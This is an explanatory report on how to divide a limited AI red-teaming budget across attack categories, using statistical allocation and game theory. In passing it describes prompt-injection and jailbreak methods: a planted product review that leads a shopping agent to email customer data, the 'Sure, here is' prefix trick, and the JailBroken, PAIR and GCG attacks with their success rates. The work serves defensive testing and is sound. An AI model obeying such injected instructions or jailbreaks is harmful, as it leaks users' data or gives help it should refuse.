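# Allocating a limited red-teaming budget across attack categories

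## Why a testing budget has to be divided, and why publication matters

Red-teaming means attacking a system as an adversary would, in order to find and fix its weaknesses. Computer-security teams have done this for decades, but developers of artificial intelligence took it up much more recently. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) offers a working definition of the practice as structured testing for flaws, usually in a controlled setting and with the developer's cooperation. It adds that the field has not agreed on the practice's scope or structure, or on how to assess an exercise.

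A red team doesn't have enough people, weeks or computing hours to test every possible attack on an AI system. A planner therefore has to decide how much of the budget each kind of attack gets, and defenses against the kinds that get little will stay weaker than they might have been. The decision is harder if attackers can find out how the budget was divided, because they can then use the kinds of attack that were tested least.

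### What an exercise consists of

*PersonaTeaming* (2025) describes the older approach to red-teaming, in which experts write hostile prompts by hand. In automated red-teaming, an AI model plays the attacker, often by altering a set of starting prompts. Automation allows many more attempts and spares human testers long exposure to harmful material. But automated methods mostly keep to risk categories and attack styles that someone chose beforehand, so they are probably better at adding attempts within a plan than at finding what the plan omitted.

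Someone or something also has to judge whether an attack worked. Automated tools often do this too. *Organization Matters* (2025), a study of red-teaming inside organisations that build generative AI, lists their two usual tasks as producing attacks and analysing risk. However, a tool is not a reliable judge of its own attacks. In *GreyZone*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark for the testing services themselves, from 10 open-source applications and 46 attack scenarios. The applications run on AI agents, which use tools to act on a user's behalf. In one scenario, an agent shops for a customer, and the attacker plays an outside seller who can post a product review. The attack succeeds if the agent emails the customer's account and order details to the attacker. A separate program, the oracle, checks this by searching the outgoing mail for real customer data, and does not count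 an agent's claim to have leaked something as a success.

A run that finds nothing is hard to interpret. The agent may have resisted, the attack may never have reached it, or the testing service may have been too weak to find a real vulnerability. Zhou and colleagues therefore separate failed attacks from runs with too little evidence, such as those that timed out. A planner who assumes every category without findings is safe will move effort away from categories that nobody has properly attacked.

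After testers find weaknesses, the developer needs to fix them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model, describes one such cycle. Internal and external testers look for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to give help it should refuse, and OpenAI then works on the weaknesses. Regression tests check the new model against jailbreaks from earlier rounds, and automated attackers try new attacks. In one set of tests, half of the prompts came from an attacker model that OpenAI had kept out of training. This matters because a model can learn to refuse the specific prompts that testers found and still comply with similar ones.

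### Why no budget reaches every attack

An attack category is a group of attacks that share one line of the budget. The planner can define a category by the harm the attacker seeks, the method, the entry point, or a combination of these.

Prompt injection shows how large a single attack category can be. In this attack, someone puts instructions in material that an AI system will read, such as a web page or an email, and the system follows them as though they came from its user. Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil is in the Context*, describe such attacks by nine properties, each with two possible values. For example, the instruction may be visible to the user or hidden, sit in one document or several, act at once or wait for a condition, and expire with the session or write itself into the agent's memory. These properties give 2⁹ = 512 configurations. A team with 60 eight-hour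 tester-days could give each about 56 minutes, leaving no time for other kinds of attack. Some configurations will be impossible on a given system (half of them if the agent has no lasting memory), but each remaining one can be tried with any number of wordings, tasks and targets. Chang and colleagues do not claim that these nine properties are the only ones that matter.

Real attackers can also try again. OpenAI reports that Astra withstood 99.79 percent of indirect prompt injections in an automated test, up from 96.23 percent. If an attacker's tries were independent and each had the remaining 0.21 percent chance of success, the probability of at least one success in a thousand tries would be about 88 percent. Actual tries are neither independent nor equally good, so this figure only indicates the scale. For its tests with attackers who adapt over several turns, OpenAI uses a stricter score,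 under which the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of n attempts.

Grouping attacks into a few broad classes makes testing easier to plan, but it does not reduce the number of possible attacks. *SoK* (2026), which presents a catalogue of prompt injections called PIAtlas, groups them into six classes by how they are constructed and notes that a team can test the classes one by one. The classes also give automated attackers a structure to work from. However, a team can test all six classes and still miss most of the attacks in each.

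### Three things that people call coverage

Although a statement that testing "covered" a risk can refer to the categories on a list or the work that went into them, coverage here means only how much of the space of possible attacks the testing has reached. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) uses the word in a similar sense, for a comprehensive view of everything in a system that could cause harm. It also reports the criticism that in-house teams fall short of such coverage because they lack diversity and favour the developer's own classification of harms.

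A list of categories is easy to complete but can hide large gaps, because checking properties one at a time doesn't reveal which combinations are missing. Chang and colleagues examined nine collections of test attacks and found that together they covered the individual properties broadly. But 19 of the 144 possible pairs of properties appeared in none of the collections. Among the 36 pairs made up only of the less common properties, 15 were missing.

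A testing budget measures effort in tester-days, attack attempts or computing cost, and effort can grow enormously without reaching anything new. LLMail-Inject, one of the nine collections, contains 208,095 distinct attacks on an email assistant, organised around four scenarios that fix the attacker's goal. Kennedy and colleagues describe a public exercise that enrolled 457 people, who worked on three scenarios: a meal planner, a travel adviser and a film guide that was supposed to keep plots secret. A large and varied group may well think of attacks that a company's own staff would miss, which is a good reason to recruit one, but we can't tell from the enrolment figure alone whether this group did.

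A small experiment by Chang and colleagues more directly separates the number of tests from the range of attacks they cover. They took 40 existing test cases, all of which GPT-5.6-Luna, a recent model, resisted. They then rewrote each case so that the injected instruction took effect only when a condition was met, stayed on the user's topic and changed only the content of what the agent produced. Seven of the 40 rewritten attacks succeeded against the same model. The sample is small and the attacks come from one office-work setting, but both rounds used the same number of tests, and a team that stopped after the first would have reported that the model resisted every attack. Measuring coverage is a separate statistical problem because nobody can list every possible attack.

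### Testing protects only through repair

Finding a weakness does not remove it. To keep the two apart, a planner needs a quantity that moves only when the system changes. Call the loss to the defender from a successful attack in some category the stake, and the chance that an attack there still works after testing and repair the residual vulnerability. Exposure is their product, the expected loss if the attacker chooses that category:

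exposure = stake × residual vulnerability

Suppose the stake in a category is 100 and attacks succeed 30 percent of the time, so exposure is 30. Testers spend three weeks on the category and find two holes, but exposure is still 30. If engineers close both holes and the success rate drops to 10 percent, exposure falls to 10. If the developer instead publishes the holes without closing them, attackers no longer have to search for them and the success rate may rise, in which case the testing has done harm.

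Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025), in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, note that many well-known weaknesses of AI systems have no known fix. For example, more than a decade of research has made little progress against slightly altered images that cause a classifier to misidentify an object. They recommend layers of other safeguards that make attacks harder, and in some cases a longer wait before disclosure. A tester-day improves protection only if somebody can act on the findings, and attack categories differ a good deal in this respect. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* records a related worry, that exercises sometimes serve as performance, and favours approaches that combine finding flaws with working on solutions.

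Secrecy has risks too. Sinha and colleagues describe how researchers found a way to extract training data from a model and told OpenAI, which patched it. Google later released models with the same weakness, and Sinha and colleagues think better coordination might have prevented this. Outsiders also need some account of the testing to judge a developer's claims, and they often get only a partial one. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) reviewed six exercises from public reports and found that industry teams do not disclose all their methods.

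Even if a developer publishes no working attacks, a report of where its testers worked can help attackers. If the report shows that testers spent forty days on one category and two days on another, an attacker can see that the second category was tested less and start looking for weaknesses there.

### Hazards that react and hazards that do not

Whether publishing the allocation matters depends on who reads it. An accidental failure, such as a wrong figure in a summary, does not become more common in one area because testers were busy in another. Some attackers are similar in that they have one method and keep using it. A fixed attacker is one whose attack shares, the fractions of attacks that fall in each category, do not depend on where testing was done. A responding attacker learns where testing was done and chooses the category that then benefits them most. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How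 Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, make the same distinction between an earthquake or a tornado and an attacker who studies the defender's allocation before choosing a target.

The best way to divide a budget depends on whether attackers are fixed or respond to repairs. Suppose nine attacks in ten arrive by email and one in ten by calendar invitation, with equal stakes and equally easy repairs. Against fixed attackers, the testers should start with email, because each repair there stops nine times as many attacks. The planner may reasonably leave the calendar alone until the easy email repairs run out. Attackers who respond will switch to the calendar, so the email repairs will prevent very little harm. Against them, the planner should work on the category with the highest exposure until another is equally bad, and then work on both, giving almost no weight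 to how often attackers used each one last year.

Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009), in *Nature plays with dice*, derived this contrast mathematically for a defender with several sites and a limited resource, assuming that each unit of the resource has a constant effect. The defender should concentrate on the sites where spending achieves most when the threat is chance, but spread the resource to reduce the damage at the most vulnerable sites when the threat is a strategic opponent. Both rules differ from the common practice of dividing a budget in proportion.

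Brown and Cox give an example in which an attacker can carry out plan A, with a 30 percent chance of success, or plan B, with a 60 percent chance. A successful attack on an undefended target kills a million people. The defender can reduce that to 100,000 for one of the plans, or to 200,000 for both. An attacker who knows only these odds picks B. Concentrating the defence on B then saves 540,000 lives in expectation (0.6 × 900,000), while splitting it saves 480,000. If the attacker can instead find out in advance whether B would work, they switch to A the four times in ten that it would not. Concentrating on B still saves 540,000 lives, but splitting now saves 576,000, because it also limits the damage when the attacker switches. The change in the attacker's information is enough to make splitting the better choice. A coverage report gives an attacker less information than advance knowledge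 of success, and how far real attackers would act on it is a separate question, but it can also shift the best division towards splitting.

### Defender first, attacker second

Game theorists model this order of moves as a Stackelberg game, in which one side commits first and the other sees the commitment before choosing. For each possible division of the budget, the defender works out which category an attacker who had seen it would choose and how much harm would result, then adopts the division that leads to the least harm. Airport patrols are a standard example. Guards cannot stand everywhere, and a patient observer can learn their habits, so the defender often does best to randomise the schedule and assume that the attacker knows the odds. The US Federal Air Marshals Service, the Coast Guard and Los Angeles International Airport have all used such models, according to *Incentive-Aware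 AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* (Kim, Choo and colleagues, 2026), which proposes the same approach for evaluating AI systems. Brown and Cox note that credible information about defences can also help the defender by deterring some attackers altogether.

The planner starts with the attack categories and estimates, for each one, the stake, the attack share and how quickly testing and repair reduce vulnerability. The planner then divides the budget, moves effort between categories as results come in, and judges how much of the attack space the testers reached. The next step is to assess how well the division would work against attackers who learn of it, and how many of them would actually change their plans. The decision about what to publish comes last, but the planner should settle the likely answer before testing begins, because it determines what attackers will be able to read.

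## Defining the attack categories and estimating the inputs

Suppose an attacker hides an instruction in a shared document, and an AI office assistant that reads the document writes malware for the attacker. A planner could classify this attack by harm, as help with cybercrime, by method, as a hidden instruction, or by entry point, as an attack that arrives in a document. The choice affects who tests the attack, which estimates apply to it and how many days of testing it gets.

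### Harm, method, entry point or a grid

*Against The Achilles' Heel* (Lin, Mu et al., 2024) surveyed 129 papers and found that researchers usually sort risks by type of harm. Others sort them by the developer's usage policy, the people who would be harmed, the subject area or the setting where the system is used.

Harm categories make the stake easier to estimate, because the attacks in one category do similar damage. They are less useful to engineers, because one category can contain attacks that work in unrelated ways. They also overlap, since one malicious prompt can present several risks, as Lin and colleagues point out. The planner therefore needs a rule for assigning such a prompt to a category. Without one, two teams may test the same attack without either taking responsibility for fixing the vulnerability.

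Lin and colleagues propose sorting attack methods into four groups by what each attack exploits. The first group uses a model's tendency to continue a text, for example by getting it to begin its answer with "Sure, here is". The second exploits its training to follow instructions, and the third exploits abilities such as reasoning and knowledge of many languages. The fourth changes the model's parameters or settings directly, so a developer that keeps those private can give it very little of the budget. Method categories suit testers, who tend to specialise, but they make the stake hard to estimate, because one role-play prompt may produce an insult and another a recipe for poison.

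Categorizing attacks by entry point is most useful for agents, which read web pages, files and the output of other programs as well as the user's messages. A developer can often put one control at each entry point, so each category corresponds to a fix. The drawback is that each category groups together everything an attacker might do after getting in.

A grid that combines two of these bases is more precise, but it grows quickly. Six harms crossed with ten methods make 60 cells, so a team with 60 tester-days could spend only one day on each. It is probably better to use the grid to look for gaps and then merge its cells into a handful of budget lines.

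### What three current lists would leave out

A published list of attacks is a convenient starting point, but it reflects its compilers' purpose. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems kept by an American non-profit research organisation, has 16 tactics. Most are stages of an intrusion, such as reconnaissance, initial access, privilege escalation and exfiltration (getting stolen data out). This suits a company worried about break-ins, but no tactic covers a user who asks a chatbot for abusive text or for help in attacking somebody else. Some of the techniques in the catalogue also give testers little to do. In one, the attacker reads journals and conference proceedings to learn how the victim's AI works, and no change to the model would prevent that.

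The Open Worldwide Application Security Project, a non-profit foundation known as OWASP, publishes a list of ten risks for applications that use language models. OWASP (2026) released the current edition in August. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) gives the entries in order:

1. prompt injection
2. sensitive information disclosure
3. excessive agency, meaning more tools, permissions or independence than the system needs
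4. supply chain
5. data and model poisoning
6. unbounded consumption, such as running up the victim's computing bill
7. misinformation
8. hidden context exposure
9. vector and embedding weaknesses, which affect how an application stores and retrieves text
10. improper output handling

These entries mix methods, consequences and design faults, so they overlap considerably. Zhou and colleagues' shopping attack, which involves a planted review and leaked customer details, fits the first three entries equally well. Abusive text and help with cyberattacks have no entries of their own. A planner could put both under prompt injection, because OWASP's definition includes input from legitimate users, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. But that single entry would then cover most of what a chatbot developer worries about. OWASP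 keeps a separate list for agents and advises that neither list is complete without the other.

Lists of harms have the opposite gap. HarmBench is a collection of 200 harmful requests for testing chatbots. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi et al., 2026), a study of what attacks cost, sorts these requests into six categories: harassment and bullying, misinformation, cybercrime, chemical and biological weapons or drugs, other illegal activities, and general harm. None of these categories covers an outsider planting instructions in a document to steal the user's data.

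| Attack to be tested | ATLAS tactics | OWASP list | HarmBench categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with cyberattacks on others | No line | No line of its own | Cybercrime |
| Prompt injection through documents | Spread over several stages | Prompt injection | No line |
| Abusive text | No line | No line of its own | Harassment and bullying |

A list can also be too general. Kennedy and colleagues report the criticism that popular classifications of harm are hard to apply to a particular deployment because its users have their own norms and ways of speaking. In one of their exercises, testers attacked office software using six categories from a leading classification, then assessed how useful the classification had been. A planner can check the categories with less effort before testing begins by asking two people to sort twenty known attacks into them. If the two often disagree, or some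 attacks fit nowhere, the categories need revising.

### Splitting, merging and shared repairs

If a planner divides 60 tester-days equally among help with cyberattacks, prompt injection through documents and abusive text, each category gets 20 days. If a colleague then splits abusive text into harassment, hate speech and sexual content, there are five categories and each gets 12 days. The three kinds of abusive text now get 36 days in total, and help with cyberattacks has lost eight, although nobody has learned anything new about it.

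Published lists differ enough to change how much time each category gets under an equal split. The harm lists in Lin and colleagues' survey run from five broad areas to 61 specific types, so an equal split of 60 eight-hour days would give each entry 12 days on the shortest list and slightly less than one on the longest. Lists also change between exercises. ATLAS had 66 techniques in September 2025, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2025), and 84 in November, according to Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained*. Under the same budget, the time per technique would have fallen from about 7.3 hours to 5.7 in two months. MITRE (2026) has since moved to monthly releases.

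A better basis for splitting or merging categories is whether the same repair would stop their attacks. If one permission rule would stop an agent from obeying instructions in both emails and calendar invitations, but these are separate categories, the second team may spend its time rediscovering weaknesses that the first team's repair will close. Such overlaps are common, since a single defence often works against several techniques. The September 2025 version of ATLAS listed only 26 mitigations for its 66 techniques. Incident reports can help to identify these overlaps. MITRE (2026) mapped attacks on OpenClaw, an open-source agent, and identified "chokepoint" techniques on which the attackers relied. Blocking one of these techniques should stop many seemingly different attacks.

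Merging attacks with different repairs also hides the weak part of a category in the average. A category with a vulnerability of 0.5 may consist of one half at 0.1 and another at 0.9. An attacker who can tell the halves apart will use the one at 0.9.

### Estimating the stake

The planner needs four inputs for each category: the stake, the attack share, the vulnerability before testing, and the effort per finding. Estimates of the stake rely mostly on expert judgement, supported by any recorded costs of past incidents. Only the ratios between stakes matter for dividing a fixed budget, so experts can set the worst category at 100 and rate the others against it.

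Incident costs are a poor guide to disasters that have not happened yet. They also go out of date when a developer gives a system new powers. Pete Pickerill, co-founder of the database company Liquibase, told the software-security firm ReversingLabs that a manipulated agent can take harmful action, not just produce an embarrassing response as a chatbot can. A stake estimated for prompt injection into a chatbot will therefore be too low for an agent with access to email and files.

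A planner can also overestimate the stake. OWASP recommends that developers assume someone will fool the model and limit what it can do when that happens. These limits reduce the stake even if the attack works as often as before. A planner who rates the stake as though the agent could reach a whole database, when it can reach only one record, will spend too much on that category.

Experts should also agree on what counts as a success before they rate how much harm it would do. Many tests count any harmful answer as one success, whether it contains a vague paragraph or working code. Ehghaghi and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their study and recommend weighting results by severity. The stake is the defender's loss, which may differ a good deal from what the attacker hopes to gain.

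### Estimating the attack share

Incident logs can be a misleading source for attack shares, as OWASP's experience with its 2026 list shows. Earlier editions relied on a vote among practitioners. According to ReversingLabs, this time the project also collected 7,714 incident records from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms, and used automated classifiers to sort the 6,639 that had enough detail. The final ranking gave the vote three-quarters of the weight and the incidents one-quarter.

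Practitioners voted prompt injection first, though it would not have made the top ten by incident count alone. OWASP, quoted by Infosecurity Magazine, says teams work hard to stop prompt injection, so fewer successful attacks reach a public database. Misinformation ranked low in the vote but high in the incident records.

OWASP's explanation is plausible, but the count could also be low because few people attempted the attack, and a log of successes doesn't show which is true. If attackers try two methods equally often, and one works 2 percent of the time and the other 20 percent, the log will contain ten incidents of the second for every one of the first. A planner who treats shares of incidents as shares of attempts will then put the first method at 9 percent instead of 50. Correcting this requires dividing each count by that method's success rate. A developer's own records of blocked attempts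 are better evidence, although they omit whatever the detector failed to recognise.

Public records have other faults as a source of attack shares. Many misinformation incidents involve no attacker, since a model can make confident errors on its own. The OWASP ranking doesn't measure attack share, because voters presumably considered each risk's severity as well as its frequency. ATLAS provides a rougher check by rating the evidence for each technique as Feasible, Demonstrated or Realized. Feasible means the technique has worked in a research or academic setting. A Feasible rating can justify a low attack share, but not a specific number.

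### Estimating the initial vulnerability

The initial vulnerability is usually the fraction of harmful requests for which an attack succeeded in earlier tests. That fraction is specific to the attack, the number of tries and the version of the model. *Risk Under Pressure* shows how much each of these matters.

Ehghaghi and colleagues tested ten models from three families, all small enough to have at most 8 billion parameters and all free for anyone to download. They used HarmBench and a second benchmark of 100 requests, allowed up to ten queries per request, and repeated every test with ten random seeds. Another model judged whether the answers were harmful. They compared three attacks:

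- JailBroken wraps the request in one of eight templates, such as a role-play or an encoding.
- PAIR uses a second model to rewrite the prompt after each failure.
- GCG uses access to the target's internals to find a string of characters that makes it comply.

JailBroken succeeded on 50 percent of the HarmBench requests against an early version of Tulu 3 that had been trained on example answers, and on 90 percent against the finished model. A team that took its estimate from the earlier version would have started with little more than half the finished model's rate. The choice of attack can matter even more than the stage of training. Against Qwen3-4B, GCG succeeded on 36 percent of requests and PAIR on 98 percent.

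Very low estimates are especially suspect. Ehghaghi and colleagues cite work by Nasr and others, who adapted their attacks to each of 12 recent defences and broke them more than 90 percent of the time, although the original reports had put the defences' failure rates near zero. A sensible starting value is the success rate of the best attack available to a real attacker, with as many tries as that attacker would have. For example, PAIR needs only the ability to send prompts, so its 98 percent success rate is more relevant to the developer of a private model than GCG's 36 percent.

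### Estimating the effort per finding

The planner can estimate the number of tester-days per confirmed finding from records of past exercises, counting prompts as one finding if they exploit the same weakness. Past figures tend to understate the effort that further findings will take, because testers find the easy weaknesses first. The figures are also no longer comparable once automated tools do part of the work.

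*Risk Under Pressure* is useful here mainly because it is one of the few published studies that compare effort across harm categories on the same model. Ehghaghi and colleagues measured the computation an attacker must use. Running a model once takes about 2NL arithmetic operations, where N is the number of parameters and L is the number of tokens (pieces of text) the model processes. They added up these operations for the target, the judge and any model that helped the attacker, plus the extra computation that GCG requires. They then recorded the average amount of computation at which an attack had succeeded on half of the requests.

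Qwen3-4B-SafeRL is a version of Qwen3-4B with additional safety training. The extra training raised the computation JailBroken needed to succeed on half of the HarmBench requests by about 16 percent, from 21.2 to 24.5 trillion operations. But within the safety-trained model, the computation needed varied about fivefold between harm categories, from cybercrime at the low end to harassment at the high end. For cybercrime and other illegal activities, an attacker gained more per unit of computing than on the version without the extra training. (The paper is inconsistent about what else got worse, adding chemical and biological weapons in the text but misinformation in a figure caption.) Ehghaghi and colleagues suspect uneven training data, and cite a finding that some harms are more than three times as well represented as others in the data used for safety training.

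The fivefold range comes from one small model, one template attack and one benchmark, so a planner should not apply the number to a different system. It also measures how easily an attack succeeds, not how many days a person needs to find a weakness and help repair it. Still, it suggests that on other systems, too, a hundred attempts in one category may be a much weaker test than a hundred in another. If the budget is in computing time, the attack method also matters, since one run of 200 requests on a single graphics processor took between half an hour and an hour with JailBroken or PAIR, and three to ten hours with GCG.

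### How vulnerability falls with effort

To compare budgets, the planner needs a rule that connects days of testing with the vulnerability that remains. A simple one is

v(x) = v₀ × exp(−r x)

where v₀ is the initial vulnerability, x is the number of tester-days spent on the category, and r sets how quickly testing and repair reduce the vulnerability. With r = 0.05, each day removes about 4.9 percent of what is left, and the vulnerability halves about every 14 days. Later days therefore achieve less than earlier ones, unlike in Golany and colleagues' model.

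This curve is an assumption, but it follows from a simple model. Suppose a category has many weaknesses, testers have the same small chance of finding each one on any given day, and engineers close each one as soon as someone finds it. The expected fraction still open after x days is then exp(−r x), and the vulnerability falls in proportion if each weakness contributes equally.

The effort per finding helps to set r. Let d be the number of days per finding and q the fraction of the remaining vulnerability that one repair removes. Then

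r = −ln(1 − q) / d

If testers need four days per finding and each repair removes 18 percent of what remains, r is about 0.05. The planner can estimate q by running fresh attacks before and after a repair. Rerunning only the attack that testers found would overestimate q.

Weaknesses are never equally easy to find, so the curve underestimates how much vulnerability remains after a long period. Suppose half of them have a discovery rate of 0.09 per day and half have a rate of 0.01. The average is 0.05, and the simple curve predicts that 5 percent of the vulnerability will remain after 60 days. The true figure is 28 percent, nearly all of it from the weaknesses that are hard to find.

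The curve also fails in several situations that a planner can recognise in advance:

- **Nobody can repair the findings.** Then r is zero, and more testing leaves the vulnerability at v₀. If engineers can repair only two findings a week, days spent finding more than that add nothing until they catch up.
- **Repair cannot reach zero.** Jason Soroko of the security company Sectigo told ReversingLabs that this is true of prompt injection, because a model receives instructions and data through the same channel. The planner can add a floor f, so that v(x) = f + (v₀ − f) × exp(−r x). With v₀ at 0.5 and a floor of 0.1, 60 days leave a vulnerability of 0.12, while the simple curve gives 0.025.
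- **A repair has side effects.** The additional safety training for Qwen3-4B used hostile prompts in ordinary language. It reduced PAIR's success rate from 98 to 75 percent but raised GCG's from 36 to 67.
- **Someone invents a new method.** The vulnerability can then jump back up overnight, and the planner has to restart the curve from a new v₀.
- **Testing needs a minimum campaign.** Attacks on an agent may require a working mailbox, realistic files and a program that checks for leaks. If this takes m days to build, the vulnerability stays at v₀ until day m and only then begins to fall. Three days on a category with a five-day set-up would achieve nothing, so the planner should either fund it properly or leave it out.

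### The running example

In this invented example, a developer has 60 tester-days to red-team an assistant that answers questions and reads users' documents. The planner has chosen three attack categories, and r is 0.05 per day in each.

| Category | Stake | Initial vulnerability | Attack share | Starting exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: help with cyberattacks | 100 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 80 |
| B: prompt injection through documents | 80 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 40 |
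| C: abusive text | 25 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 20 |

The starting exposure is based on the initial vulnerability and does not include the attack share. A has the highest exposure but attracts the fewest attacks, while C has the lowest exposure and attracts the most, so the best division of the 60 days will be very different for fixed and responding attackers.

A and C are types of harm and B is an entry point, so the planner needs a rule for attacks that fit two categories, such as a document that tells the assistant to write abuse. Here every attack that arrives in a document belongs to B. The example also assumes that work on one category does not help with the others, which is doubtful for A and C because the same role-play template might defeat the refusals in both. For simplicity, it also uses equal values of r and gives A and C the same initial vulnerability. *Risk Under Pressure* suggests that,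 in real tests, help with cyberattacks might well take less effort to obtain than abusive text.

Rough inputs are enough for some decisions, such as ranking the categories by starting exposure. Category A stays first unless its stake or its initial vulnerability is less than half the estimate, and C would need twice its estimated stake to match B. If experts disagree by less than that, resolving the disagreement will not change the order, although it may change the number of days each category gets.

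How the planner draws the categories can matter as much as the estimates. If the planner gives A, B and C 20 days each, exposure falls to about 29 in A, 15 in B and 7 in C. If the planner splits C into three categories and again divides the 60 days equally, A gets 12 days and its exposure falls only to 44.

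## Dividing the budget when attackers keep their habits

The budget is simplest to divide when the attacker is fixed, meaning they don't react to the testing. Even then, the best division depends on what the testing is for. A red team may want to estimate how often attacks succeed overall, find as many failures as possible, or reduce the expected loss from attacks. A failure is a trial (one attack attempt) in which the attack works.

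Suppose a team has 300 trials for three equally important categories. Attempts to get insults from a chatbot succeed 50 percent of the time, attempts to get dangerous medical advice 10 percent, and attempts to get help with poisons 2 percent. If the team only wants to find as many failures as possible, it should spend all 300 trials on insults, which would produce about 150. An equal split would produce about 62. But the 150 failures may come from a handful of weaknesses, and the team would have learned nothing about medical advice or poisons.

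In practice a team doesn't know the failure rates in advance, so it has to explore first. *CART* (2026), an automated red-teaming method, tests broadly across risk categories and then devotes more of the remaining rounds to those that produce failures. This suits a team that needs examples of failures for engineers to work on, but it is less suitable for measuring how safe a system is, because the trials concentrate where the system is weakest.

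### Estimating an overall failure rate

A developer may want one figure for the whole system, perhaps to compare two versions. That figure is the average of the categories' failure rates, weighted by importance. Against a fixed attacker, the natural weight for each category is its share of attacks.

Let W be a category's weight, p its failure rate and n the number of trials it gets. The standard deviation of a single trial is σ = √(p(1 − p)), which is largest when p is 0.5 and shrinks as p approaches 0 or 1. The variance of the overall estimate is the sum, over all categories, of

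W²σ² / n

One more trial in a category reduces the variance by W²σ² / [n(n + 1)]. Morikawa, Pervin and Kim (2026), in *TS-Neyman*, show that a team gets the best division at any budget by always placing the next trial where this reduction is largest. The reductions then end up roughly equal, which means that Wσ/n is about the same in every category. The number of trials should therefore be proportional to weight times standard deviation:

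n = total trials × Wσ / (sum of Wσ over all categories)

This is Neyman allocation, which Jerzy Neyman published in 1934. In the example, the standard deviations are 0.5 for insults, 0.3 for medical advice and 0.14 for poisons. Because the categories have equal weights, each one's share of the 300 trials is its standard deviation divided by the total, 0.94. That gives about 160 trials for insults, 96 for medical advice and 45 for poisons, which add up to 301 because of rounding.

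The gain over an equal split is fairly small. Neyman allocation gives a standard error of 1.8 percentage points, compared with 2.0 for an equal split of 100 trials per category. An equal split would need about 366 trials in total to match it. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, found a similar difference on a set of 3,000 exam-style questions. They grouped the questions by how uncertain a smaller model was about the answers, then compared ways of dividing the checking among the groups. Compared with plain random sampling, an equal division reduced mean squared error by 9 percent on average over several budgets, their approximation to Neyman allocation by 16 percent, and exact Neyman allocation, which a real team could not calculate in advance, by 17 percent.

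If trials differ in cost, the team should also divide each category's Wσ by the square root of its cost per trial, as Morikawa and colleagues note. For example, if having an expert grade the answers about poisons makes each trial four times as expensive, the number of poison trials should halve relative to the others.

### Running a pilot first

Neyman allocation requires standard deviations that the team doesn't yet know. *Position* (Jo and Wilson, 2026) sets out a two-step version. The team runs the same small number of trials in every category, estimates the standard deviations from the results, and uses the formula to divide the remaining trials among the categories. With ten pilot trials per category and accurate estimates, the totals in the example would be about 154, 96 and 50.

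However, ten trials are unlikely to give accurate estimates. If attacks succeed 2 percent of the time, there is an 82 percent chance that all ten trials will fail to get help with poisons. If they all fail, the estimated standard deviation is zero, and the formula gives the category no more trials. Morikawa and colleagues tested the two-step method on a collection of online comments and found that small pilots could increase its error more than tenfold.

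One remedy is to add a constant to every standard deviation before dividing the trials. Liu and colleagues estimate the standard deviations from the smaller model's answers and add 0.75 to each. In the example, this constant would change the division to about 118, 99 and 84 trials. Even if the estimate for poisons were zero, that category would get about 74. However, the constant also moves the division closer to an equal split, so it loses some of its precision. The team can also keep revising the estimates during testing, which makes the pilot less critical.

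### How a grave category can get two trials

Neyman allocation ignores the stakes in each category. Suppose that insults and medical advice each make up 49 percent of attacks and poisons make up 2 percent. With the same failure rates as before, poisons would get about two of the 300 trials, and there is a 96 percent chance that neither trial would find a failure.

This division is reasonable for estimating the overall failure rate. Even if attacks in the poisons category actually succeeded 10 percent of the time, the overall rate would rise by only 0.16 percentage points. But a developer who publishes that rate may know almost nothing about the attacks that could kill someone.

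The planner can correct this by estimating the expected loss per attack instead of the failure rate. Each category's weight is then its attack share multiplied by its stake. If the stake for poisons is 100 times that for each other category, poisons get 125 trials instead of two.

Another option is to guarantee every category a minimum number of trials. Zhou, Xie and Liu (2026), in *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates*, suggest how such a minimum might vary. They consider a developer who has updated a model and wants to know whether its accuracy rose, fell or stayed about the same. An AI judge predicts the result for every prompt, and people check some of the predictions. Under Neyman allocation, people rarely check prompts on which the judge is confident. But a confident judge can still be wrong, and each result from a rarely checked prompt counts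 heavily in the estimate. The developer has to allow for such errors, so reaching a conclusion takes longer even if none occur. With a judge that was right 99.9 percent of the time, Neyman allocation actually took more labels than with one that was right 93.3 percent of the time.

Zhou, Xie and Liu instead set a minimum for each prompt in proportion to how far the result could fall below the judge's prediction. They measure that shortfall in accuracy, not harm, so the comparison with red-teaming is only an analogy. Still, it suggests giving a category that looks safe a larger minimum if a mistake about it would be more serious.

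### Finding failures compared with measuring accuracy

*Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (Asgari, Olsthoorn and Panichella, 2026) examined whether the same tests can both find many failures and give a good estimate of the failure rate. The study used 17 models that classify computer code. Some detect duplicated code, some security flaws, and some technical debt, meaning shortcuts that make code harder to maintain. The researchers compared 13 ways of choosing 200 tests and repeated each run 30 times. Every method except random sampling relied on a signal such as the model's confidence, and the researchers tried seven of these signals.

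The results for security flaws show the conflict. The ranges cover the seven signals.

| Way of choosing 200 tests | Error in estimated accuracy (percentage points) | Failures found |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 3.4 | 77 |
| KCenterHT: random sampling within groups that span the range of predicted risk | 2.8–3.3 | 76–77 |
| SSRS: Neyman allocation among groups | 2.9–5.9 | 66–79 |
| DeepEST: adaptive search for failures | 8.4–9.6 | 71–95 |

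KCenterHT gave some of the best accuracy estimates but found no more failures than random sampling. DeepEST found up to 95 failures, but its error was more than twice that of random sampling, even after a correction for how it chose tests. A red team that hunts for failures should therefore be wary of generalizing from its success rate to the whole system.

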